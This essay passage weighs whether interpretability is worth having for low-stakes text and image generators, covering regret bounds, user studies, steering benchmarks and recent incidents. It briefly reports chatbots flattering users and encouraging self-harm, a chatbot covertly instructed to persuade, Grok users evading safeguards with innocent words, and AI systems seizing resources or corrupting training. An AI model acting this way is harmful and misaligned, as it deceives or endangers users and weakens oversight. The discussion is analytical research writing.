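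A larger sample of the same kind cannot fix this kind of mismatch. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem in medicine partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that a model works on new cases. If researchers knew the mechanism behind a failure, they could predict which untested requests would trigger it. They would still have to test the prediction, and the rhyme studies suggest that such knowledge is still incomplete.

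### Correcting errors in use

A developer can also release a model, watch for errors and retrain it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), made the most precise argument that this is enough when each error does little harm. He wanted to separate an easier part of the alignment problem from the danger of sudden catastrophe, and he wasn't writing about interpretability.

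Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average behaviour over a long period matters, and that period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. His goal is for the model's total value to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

O(ρk√T)

- T is the number of decisions, such as the number of poems the model writes.
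- ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can matter, measured as the difference in value between the best and worst possible outputs, assuming that the model behaves well from then on.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can train the model on the result of any one of them.
- O(…) means "at most this, multiplied by some constant".

Suppose that a bad poem wastes at most one minute, that each result reaches the model 1,000 poems later, and that users request 100 million poems. If we ignore the constant, the bound is 1 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million minutes, or six seconds per poem. After 10 billion poems, the bound is 100 million minutes, or 0.6 seconds per poem. The total loss can keep growing while the average shrinks towards zero.

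A service that writes 100 million poems a day and retrains once a month has a delay, k, of about 3 billion poems. The bound would then exceed one minute per poem for millions of years, which makes it useless because no poem can waste more than a minute. It is fairer to treat each month's poems as one large decision with a k of 1. The average loss is then about one minute divided by the square root of the number of months, or six seconds after 100 months. The average loss therefore falls as the developer retrains more times, regardless of how many poems the model writes in between.

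Christiano's argument does not depend on tests resembling later use. When users start making new kinds of requests, the model may do badly for a while, but the developer trains it on those requests and it adapts. If each error does little harm, the errors made before the model adapts also do little harm in total.

Christiano's argument assumes that nothing irreversible can happen before the developer retrains the model. He has in mind AI systems that seize resources or corrupt their own training, but the assumption can also fail in smaller ways. If a teenager posts a cruel AI-generated poem about a classmate, retraining the model next month won't undo the humiliation. The argument's mathematical guarantee also holds only for convex losses, where the measure of error is shaped like a single bowl, so that going downhill always leads towards the bottom. The losses of neural networks don't have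 this shape. Christiano acknowledges the gap but expects a similar result in practice, because any difficulty in finding the best model would also hold back an aligned one.

The premise Christiano considers hardest is a good objective, meaning a training signal that rewards the outputs that are actually better. A rater who doesn't know the museum's opening times may approve a fluent page with the wrong ones, and repeated retraining on that approval won't correct the error. Christiano thinks a good objective will probably require something like knowing what the model knows. So his argument may depend on a kind of interpretability, even though it seems at first to make interpretability unnecessary.

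He also warns that many low-stakes decisions can add up to a bad outcome. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do great damage there, one step at a time, if people couldn't understand what it was doing. A chatbot that leaned slightly towards one political party in millions of answers might never give an answer that a rater would mark as wrong, so the developer would have no errors to train on.

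## The view that interpretability is valuable even when stakes are low

Researchers who hold this view argue that people want to change and check what a generator produces, and that understanding the model helps them do both. For example, someone may want to know how a chatbot writes so they can get a better birthday poem, even if they agree that a bad poem harms nobody and that testing is the best reason to trust the chatbot.

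### Eight reasons, and which of them assume serious harm

Schneider gives eight reasons why explanations matter more for generative models than they did for earlier models. Many of these reasons depend on high-stakes uses, so they would not persuade someone who thinks poems and pictures are harmless.

| Reason | The argument | Does it assume serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting outputs | Users want results that fit their preferences | No |
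| Verifying outputs | Generators write fluently even when they are wrong | No, though checking matters more when errors cost more |
| Difficulty of automatic scoring | Many outputs have no right answer to compare them with | No |
| Reach | Schoolchildren and other vulnerable people use generators | Mostly |
| Unknown uses | Nobody can foresee everything people will ask for | Yes, because an unforeseen but harmless use calls for no precautions |
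| High-impact uses | People in distress ask chatbots for advice | Yes |
| Security and safety | Attackers could manipulate elections or get instructions for terrorism | Yes |
| Accountability and law | Several companies may share responsibility for one system | Mostly, though a harmless picture can still cause a copyright dispute |

The argument about adjusting outputs starts from the fact that generators let users take on some of the developer's role. Schneider's example is OpenAI's GPT store, where people who can't program offer applications they have built by uploading documents and writing instructions. These people have the same reasons as developers to want to know why their application goes wrong. Someone who asks for a warm birthday poem and gets an overly sentimental one has the same problem on a smaller scale. An explanation could save them from having to guess which words in the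 request caused it.

Verification matters because a reader can't tell from the prose that a museum's opening time is wrong. Schneider hopes explanations will expose such errors, but adds that people must be able to check the explanations too. A wrong explanation could lead someone to reject a correct answer or accept a false one. An explanation therefore saves work only if it is quicker to check than the claim itself, which is unlikely for a simple fact like an opening time.

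The testing view relies on someone being able to count failures, so the difficulty of scoring is a problem for it. Schneider cites research in which people rated gold-standard summaries comparatively poorly, so a model that matched the standard wouldn't necessarily write good summaries. The problem is smaller for faults that a checker can count, such as birthday cakes without candles.

### When something breaks

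The statistician Peng (2017) argues in *When do we need interpretability?* that interpretability is useful for any model people rely on, because someone has to repair the model when it goes wrong and can't do so without knowing what to adjust. He contrasts a Netflix viewer, who only cares whether they like the recommended film, with someone studying air pollution and lung cancer, who may need a model they can interpret. Peng expects this distinction to disappear, because a lack of interpretability is fine "until it's not", as when the recommendations go wrong.

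He also predicts that interpretability will follow the same path as reproducibility in science. Researchers used to think only some studies needed to be reproducible, but many now expect it of all studies. The disclosure rules for generators in the EU's AI Act don't yet require interpretability.

The textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* shows how interpretability can help developers fix a model, using the example of a classifier that mistakes some huskies for wolves. An interpretation would show that the model was relying on snow in the background, and the developer could then add photographs of huskies in snow to the training data. In *On the practical applications of AI interpretability*, Jiang complains that companies with unreliable text generators usually work around the errors by having a second model judge the outputs, writing extremely detailed prompts, or trying again.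 He thinks that raising the model's accuracy from, say, 75% to 90% would make many of these workarounds unnecessary and save a lot of money, but he has no measurements to support this.

Peng treats interpretability as a kind of insurance, so its value depends on how often models break and what other repairs would cost. Developers of generators don't have to do all the interpretability work in advance, because they keep the network and can examine it after a fault such as the missing candles appears. But they can't develop a reliable method for examining it at short notice. The argument therefore gives a company more reason to invest in research on such methods than to study every model before release.

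### What users say they want to know

Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, held nine workshops to ask 43 employees of a large technology company what they would want explained. Seventeen were software engineers by job title, and most of the others were researchers, data scientists or software architects. Participants imagined an engineer called Alex whose team had just received a model that could translate code, complete it or write it from a description in English. They looked at real outputs and wrote down everything Alex would want to ask.

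The researchers sorted the questions into 11 kinds. The most common kind, at about 16%, was about inputs, such as how specific a request has to be. The next most common were about what the model can produce, how it works overall, how well it performs, and how to change a request to get a better result. Questions about why the model had produced a particular output ranked seventh.

A developer could answer many of these questions through disclosure, by testing the model and publishing the results. Sun and colleagues conclude that users' needs don't match the research community's focus on visualising models' internal representations. However, participants liked a mock-up that used the model's attention weights to highlight which parts of a request had influenced a piece of code, because it would show them what to change. One participant wondered whether learning to phrase requests properly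 was any different from learning a programming language. The models of 2022 made many mistakes, and users of today's much stronger models may have other questions.

Research on the arts deals with uses closer to writing birthday poems. *Exploring XAI for the Arts* (2023) argues that the arts are a good place to try out explanations because they need models about as reliable as those in health care, but with far fewer life-critical consequences. *Explainability-in-Action* (2025) argues that explanations are valuable to the extent that they help artists get the results they want, and that a full account of the model's workings isn't necessary, but adds that artists who work seriously with a generator often need some theory, such as what its components do. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026) describes dancers who learn how a model behaves by moving and seeing how it responds,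 without looking at any activations.

Blind artists cannot check a picture by looking at it. In *Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists* (2024), participants worried that image generators would reinforce stereotypes about blindness, and asked how the tools had learned about the world. The study suggests that automatic descriptions of each image could give such artists more control. These would help them adjust a picture, but would cover only the output and not explain how the tool had learned.

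In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) had seventeen artists and hobbyists each complete four image tasks, two by trial and error and two with a comic-style tutorial on how image generators work. Beforehand, ten said they understood the inner workings of these tools, but many thought the tools searched the web and combined the pictures they found. Sixteen said the tutorial helped them understand how a generator turns text into an image. Average satisfaction was 3.9 out of 5 with the tutorial and 3.4 without it. Four participants resisted the tutorial because they feared it would limit their creativity, and another said "knowing the background doesn't mean you can get better output".

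None of this shows that explanations improve pictures or code. The workshop leaders asked people for as many questions as they could think of, so a large number was to be expected. Liu and colleagues say they didn't use the ratings to judge whether the tutorial worked, and one participant rated himself "not confused" on a task where his first few images had left out the cat. A better test would have independent judges compare pictures made with an explanation to pictures made by people who spent the same time on extra attempts. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review of 63 articles, found no standard framework for evaluating explanations of generators.

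The general public also cares less about explanations when less is at stake. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 170 Americans how important it was for accurate AI systems to be explainable. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median answer was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. This is consistent with interpretability having some value at low stakes, but the survey measured what people think they want, which may differ from what would help them.

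### An explanation made without opening the model

If a user's main question is how to change a request, an explanation can concentrate on the request. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, search for the smallest part of a prompt that is responsible for an unwanted trait in the output. Let S be the prompt, E a set of words in it, and S∖E the prompt with those words masked. If f measures how strongly the outputs show the trait and t is the highest acceptable level, E is an explanation when

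f(S) > t and f(S∖E) < t,

and no smaller part of E would be enough. The search works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a trait, such as gloominess, a classifier that scores it, and the threshold t.
2. The software runs the prompt several times, because the same prompt can produce a gloomy story once and a cheerful one the next time. It combines the scores into f(S), for example by averaging them. If the result is not above t, there is nothing to explain.
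3. The software replaces one word with underscores, runs the new prompt the same number of times and records the score. It does this for every word.
4. Any word whose removal brings the score below t is an explanation by itself.
5. The software then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips any that contain a combination that has already worked. It stops when it has found enough explanations or runs out of time.

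In one example, the researchers gave GPT-2, an early text generator, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories were negative on average. When the researchers removed "horrible", the average became positive, although many stories were still negative.

Other explanations make less sense to a human reader. When a small model called OLMo wrote stories from a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, a classifier labelled the story right-leaning in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0, but masking the word "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1. The method had correctly found a word that affected the label, but readers could learn little from it about the model's politics.

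Goethals and colleagues then collected the 20 words most strongly associated with right-leaning stories and chose 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's stories from these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the figure fell to 31.4%. They didn't try replacing other words in the same headlines, so it isn't clear how much of the fall depended on replacing those particular words. They did make such a comparison in a test on story prompts, where paraphrasing the sentences that the method had identified reduced the average negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31. The method's advantage was small, though in nearly a third of cases the randomly chosen sentence was one that the method had also identified.

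The search also takes a lot of computing. For a prompt of 12 words and 10 runs per version, the software must generate 130 texts before it tries any combinations. A person who wants a more cheerful birthday poem would do better to ask for another draft, but a greeting-card company that uses the same prompt for a million poems might find the search worthwhile. Goethals and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people find the explanations useful.

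They describe the work as a foundation for "prompt-focused interpretability", but the method never examines the model's internal workings. It is a form of testing, like changing one entry in a pneumonia patient's record. The work supports the claim that explanations can be useful for ordinary writing, but it also weakens the case for interpretability by showing that people can get some of these explanations from outputs alone.

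The method fails when the trait doesn't depend on the prompt. If a model leans to the right whatever anyone asks, masking words won't change that, and the search will find no explanation. This failure suggests that the cause lies in the model itself. The developer might then have a reason to look inside it, or might just retrain it on more balanced text.

### Whether pictures need it more than text

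Jiang argues that interpretability is more useful for images and video than for text. People can ask a chatbot why it wrote something, and even if they have some doubts about the answer, it makes other explanations less useful. An image model that produces only pixels can't answer questions, so people need another way to find out what led to a picture.

Many people now make pictures through chatbots, which, as Schneider notes, typically combine a language model with a separate image generator. If a user asks such a chatbot why the cake has no candles, the answer comes from the language model, which didn't draw the cake, so Jiang's argument still applies. The argument also assumes that a text model's stated reasons are worth having, and Claude's mistaken account of how it added two numbers is a reason for caution. If those reasons are often false, text models need interpretability as much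 as image generators do.

Faults in pictures are also usually easier to see than a false date in a paragraph, which Jiang doesn't consider. The case for interpretability with harmless pictures is therefore mainly that it would help people adjust them, while with text it would also help people verify what they read.

### Useful and needed

Schneider writes of a "need" to adjust outputs and to verify them. People do need to do both, but they can do so without interpretability by rewording a request or looking up a fact. His argument supports only the weaker claim that interpretability would be useful if it made these tasks easier. The chapter *Importance of Interpretability* says interpretability is unnecessary for models that have no significant impact, but also calls it valuable even for film recommendations.

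These claims are compatible, and so are large parts of the two opposing views. Even Robbins accepts that people can learn from explanations he doesn't think they are owed. *Explainability-in-Action* bases the value of explanations on the results they help artists achieve, which experiments can test. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether interpretability helps enough to be worth providing when people can already reword a prompt or ask for another draft.

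Peng comes closest to showing a need for interpretability, because some faults might persist no matter how a developer rewrites the prompt, filters the outputs or retrains the model. The developer would then have to find the cause inside the model or accept the fault. For a minor fault, such as a cake generated without candles, accepting it might take less effort.

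## Whether text and image generation are low-stakes

People who call image generation low-stakes may mean a single picture, a use such as making birthday cards, or everything that one model does for all its users, and the stakes can differ for each. Leaving the candles off a birthday cake is a minor fault in one picture, but that doesn't show that the use or the model is low-stakes.

### One output, one use or a whole model

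The stakes of a single output are the harm that one text or picture can do, which is usually almost none. The stakes of a use also depend on the other outputs people might get from using a generator that way. Someone who asks about a drug dose may well get a correct answer, but the use is still high-stakes because some answers will be wrong and people act on them. The stakes of a deployed model cover all its uses, including those its developer never planned for.

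The systems that Doshi-Velez and Kim exempted from explanation each have only one use, so each system is only as high-stakes as that use. But the same chatbot writes birthday poems, answers medical questions and talks to lonely teenagers, so the harmlessness of its poems is very weak evidence that the chatbot as a whole is harmless.

### Adding up the harm

A rough measure of the stakes of a whole model is its expected harm per day:

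H = N × p × C

The expected daily cost of serious failures is N × p × C, where N is the number of outputs per day, p is the chance that an output causes a serious failure, and C is the average cost of such a failure. Suppose that a hypothetical service produces 100 million outputs a day, that one in a million causes a serious failure, and that each failure costs someone $100,000. There will be 100 serious failures a day, and they will cost $10 million in total.

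That averages only ten cents per output. If the average output is worth 50 cents to the person who asked for it, the benefits come to $50 million a day, and people are better off with the service than without it. Scale multiplies the benefits as well as the harms, so a huge number of outputs doesn't by itself mean that a model does more harm than good.

Scale changes how much prevention is worth. The illustrator who rejected 19 images could save at most 95 seconds by understanding the generator perfectly. A developer who prevented just 1% of the serious failures in this example would save $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, and would pay for the work once per model instead of once per picture. That would fund a large interpretability team or a lot of work on filters, so the developer would still have to ask which prevents more harm for the money.

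The result depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure. If one output in a billion causes a serious failure, the service causes a serious failure every ten days. By the 3/n limit, it would take 3 billion outputs without a serious failure to show that the rate is that low.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives a dollar of harm the same weight no matter who bears it, even though someone whose holiday photograph is edited by a stranger did not consent and gets nothing in return.

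A later payment can't make up for some harms, so it is a mistake to put a price on all of them. Nobody can bring back a person who has died or recall a humiliating picture that strangers have already copied.

Finally, an average doesn't show whether failures are spread out or happen all at once. If the 100 daily failures are independent, there will be between about 80 and 120 on most days, and helplines and hospitals can plan for that. But because everyone is using the same model, one fault can affect many people at the same time. A fault that appeared on one day in 1,000 and caused 100,000 serious failures that day would produce the same average, but nobody could plan for it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion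 has little effect on political views*). The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users the same spring also reached a great many people at once.

One advantage of a shared fault is that a single repair fixes it for everybody. If 100,000 doctors had the same mistaken belief, someone would have to correct each of them. This makes it more worthwhile to find the cause of a fault in a popular model, whether by looking inside it or by other means.

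### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and that the company also faces dozens of private suits.

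OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants policies for the whole industry. In August it had released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. Fortune notes that the allegations may all concern events before that release. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

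The states still have to prove these allegations. Even if they do, the suits won't show how often chatbots fail, because lawyers collect the cases that went wrong and don't count the people a chatbot helped. But the suits concern ordinary conversations with the same product that people use to write birthday poems, so nobody can dismiss them as being about a specialised, high-stakes use of AI.

If the allegations are true, fairly simple measures could have prevented some of the harm. A filter can recognise an explicit request for help with suicide, and the chatbot can then refuse and give a helpline number. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it has a safe product for teenagers. An age limit would keep many teenagers away, but it would not have protected the adults in the lawsuits.

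Replies that reinforce a delusion are harder to filter out, because each one may look merely friendly and the damage may build up over a long conversation. Interpretability might help a developer find out why a model agrees too readily. However, the states claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust. A company that had done this deliberately could start by reversing its decision, without studying any activations.

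### The Grok images

Regulators and a court have gone beyond allegations about Grok, which xAI develops and people can use on the social network X. The most detailed account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit pictures on X, including those of other people. Users soon had Grok make sexualised images of real people, some of them children. The companies told the commissioner that some users had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

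The companies said they learned of the problem on 28 December. They blocked such requests to Grok's public account on 8 January and in the other versions of Grok on 14 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children, in the 11 days up to 8 January, or about 270,000 images a day. The commissioner took no position on the number, but concluded that such images had been present on the companies' platforms. X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada.

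In June 2026, the commissioner found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law by using people's personal information without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies disagreed. They argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate, and said they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent such images.

An Amsterdam court had already issued a preliminary injunction in March. It forbids xAI and Grok from generating or distributing images in the Netherlands that undress people without their explicit permission, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). xAI's lawyers said strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January, but Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* reports that the court still saw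 reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards made such images impossible.

Other regulators have not reached a conclusion. The October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the British regulator is still gathering evidence on whether X failed to protect people from illegal content. The European Commission announced the EU's investigation in January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and that investigation was still open in early December.

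Before this happened, the companies had judged the risk to be low. In its privacy assessment, xAI mentioned that people could use the model to make sexually exploitative images, but it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a low risk because of the existing safeguards. The commissioner notes that xAI didn't consider what would happen if large numbers of users tried. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports to the EU, and that it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them. These judgements were badly wrong, and a developer who relies on the low-stakes exemption has to make the same kind of judgement about its own product.

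Interpretability probably would not have helped much. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that robust safeguards before the launch could likely have prevented the images at comparable cost. For example, xAI could have blocked users from editing photographs of strangers. It could also have relied more on checking finished pictures, since a nude picture looks the same however the request was worded. But xAI already filtered both requests and outputs, so having a filter is clearly not enough. X said in March that its and xAI's new measures had cut violations by about half, which leaves a lot of room for a better method.

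Interpretability might one day help with the Dutch court's question. Tests can't show that a model will never produce a certain kind of picture, however many it passes, but understanding how the model makes pictures might. Current methods explain far too little of a large model to support such a claim.

### How far chatbots can change people's minds

Chatbots might also do harm by changing people's opinions, even if every output looks harmless. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive chatbots can be in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of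 them former world champions, who had chosen and researched the issues and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind it. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

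The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the link was about as strong for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones. People could also barely tell when their partner was making things up. This weakens the low-stakes view where it relies on readers to notice faults.

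When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to talk about politics, which most people don't ask a chatbot to do.

Velez and colleagues studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

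The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added site features to encourage talk about economics.

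This is good evidence that a company can't easily change people's politics through a few remarks in unrelated conversations. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, so they would expect a smaller effect in a heated election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Effects that are trivial for each user can also add up across all of a model's users, which was Christiano's worry about many low-stakes decisions. If 10 million voters used the same chatbot and it really did move 1% of them, that would be 100,000 votes.

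Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion without looking inside the model, because it has to show up in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could send the same questions every week and see whether the answers became more political. Disclosing this chatbot's instructions would also have revealed what it was doing. Interpretability could be more useful for detecting a political lean that came from training, since the instructions wouldn't show it, although auditors could still look for it in the answers.

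For open persuasion, the experiment with shorter messages suggests limiting the length and speed of responses. That would be an odd rule for a general chatbot, because people often want long answers quickly.

### Rules for risky uses

Despite these cases, people use generators largely for drafts, jokes and illustrations, which they look over before using. Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. It would be wasteful to apply precautions to every request when only a few conversations need them.

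Lawmakers can avoid this by attaching a rule to the risky use. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers need adequate technical safeguards, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Providers can build both without interpretability.

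The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular sites that use AI to undress people in photographs. Interpretability wouldn't help with these sites, because their operators want to make the images and already have models that do it.

A greater difficulty for rules about uses is that requests to a general-purpose model aren't labeled with their purpose. The developer has to infer the use from the request, and will sometimes get it wrong. For example, a user who wants help with a farewell letter may be changing jobs or may be planning suicide. Rare uses can also be numerous. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and users ask how to vote in 0.01% of them, that is 10,000 conversations a day.

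Suppose a filter catches 99% of the outputs that would cause a serious failure and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In the earlier example, it would catch 99 of the 100 serious failures each day, but it would also flag about 100,000 harmless outputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an output is flagged. If the chatbot asks the user a question that takes ten seconds to answer, the false alarms would take up about 280 hours of users' time a day, which is worth it to prevent 99 serious failures. If the company closes the person's account or calls the police, the false alarms would do far more harm.

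A company can avoid much of this by selling a narrower product. A greeting-card firm could let customers choose an occasion and a style from a menu, with no free text or photo uploads. The product's stakes would then be close to those of writing birthday poems, and the low-stakes exemption would apply to it about as well as to a postal sorter. The provider of a general chatbot can't claim the exemption just because most of its outputs are poems. It needs a way to recognise dangerous requests. A probe on the model's activations might do that, but it would have to catch more dangerous requests, or raise fewer false alarms, than a text-only filter.

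## Whether interpretability gives better control over generated text

A user who finds a birthday poem too sentimental can ask for a drier one. Interpretability improves on this only if changing the model's activations, known as steering, brings the poem closer to what the user wanted than rewording the request does. Researchers can test this by giving one model the same requests and comparing steering with its main alternatives, prompting (writing instructions to the model) and fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples).

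### Adding a direction to the activations

The simplest kind of steering needs only averages. To make a model's writing more cheerful, a researcher would:

1. Collect some texts that are cheerful and some that aren't.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a vector w = (mean for cheerful texts) − (mean for other texts).
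4. Ask the model for a poem and, as it writes, replace the activations x at that layer with x + αw for every token.

If the activations were only two numbers long, the cheerful texts might average (3, 1) and the others (1, 1). Then w would be their difference, (2, 0). With α set to 0.5, adding αw would change a token's activations from (1, 4) to (2, 4). A larger α pushes harder toward cheerfulness, and a negative α pushes away from it.

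The average effect of a steering vector may hide a lot of variation between inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector that works on some inputs can have a weaker or even opposite effect on others.

### Turning up one feature

A sparse autoencoder supplies a ready-made list of directions, so the researcher doesn't have to collect examples of cheerfulness. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps. As before, the autoencoder rewrites the activations x as

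x̂ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

This copy is never perfect, so the researcher records the error, e = x − x̂. They then set the weight of one chosen feature, fₖ, to a value α, leave the other weights alone, rebuild the activations and add e back. Everything that hasn't changed cancels out, which leaves

new x = x + (α − zₖ)fₖ

This method also adds a vector, but the vector comes from the autoencoder's list, and the amount added depends on how active the feature already was. Without the error term, the model would also lose whatever the autoencoder failed to copy.

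In the best-known example, described in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (May 2024), the company found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, increased the feature's activation, and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In his own *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) reports that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

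Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to pretend nor retrained it, and called the method "a precise, surgical change". The demonstration showed that the feature affects what the model writes in the way its label suggests. It was much less impressive as a form of control, because the model brought up the bridge even when asked how to spend $10. It also included no comparison with a prompt telling the model to mention the bridge in every answer. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, describes the original experiments as qualitative.

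### The AxBench comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues made the comparison in *AXBENCH* (January 2025). They steered two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two different layers each. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features. The methods that needed training used up to 144 example texts per concept, half of which expressed the concept. For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the request.

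Each model then answered ordinary requests unrelated to the concept. A second language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, responding to the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives extra weight to low scores. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on five requests, and tested it on five others.

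Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen later collected on the same benchmark show how the scoring works. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the response and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. This answer scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the response, and any 0 makes the overall score 0.

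The average scores were as follows:

| Method | What it does | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction before the request | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small adjustment to the activations | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the model's weights | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
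| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small addition to the weights | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Adds αw, as described above | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the feature with the matching label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature reselected | Adds the feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
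| LAT | Adds the main direction of difference between random pairs of activations | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| PCA | Adds the main direction of variation among texts with the concept | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Probe | Adds the direction a probe uses to detect the concept | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Adds a vector trained only to steer | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

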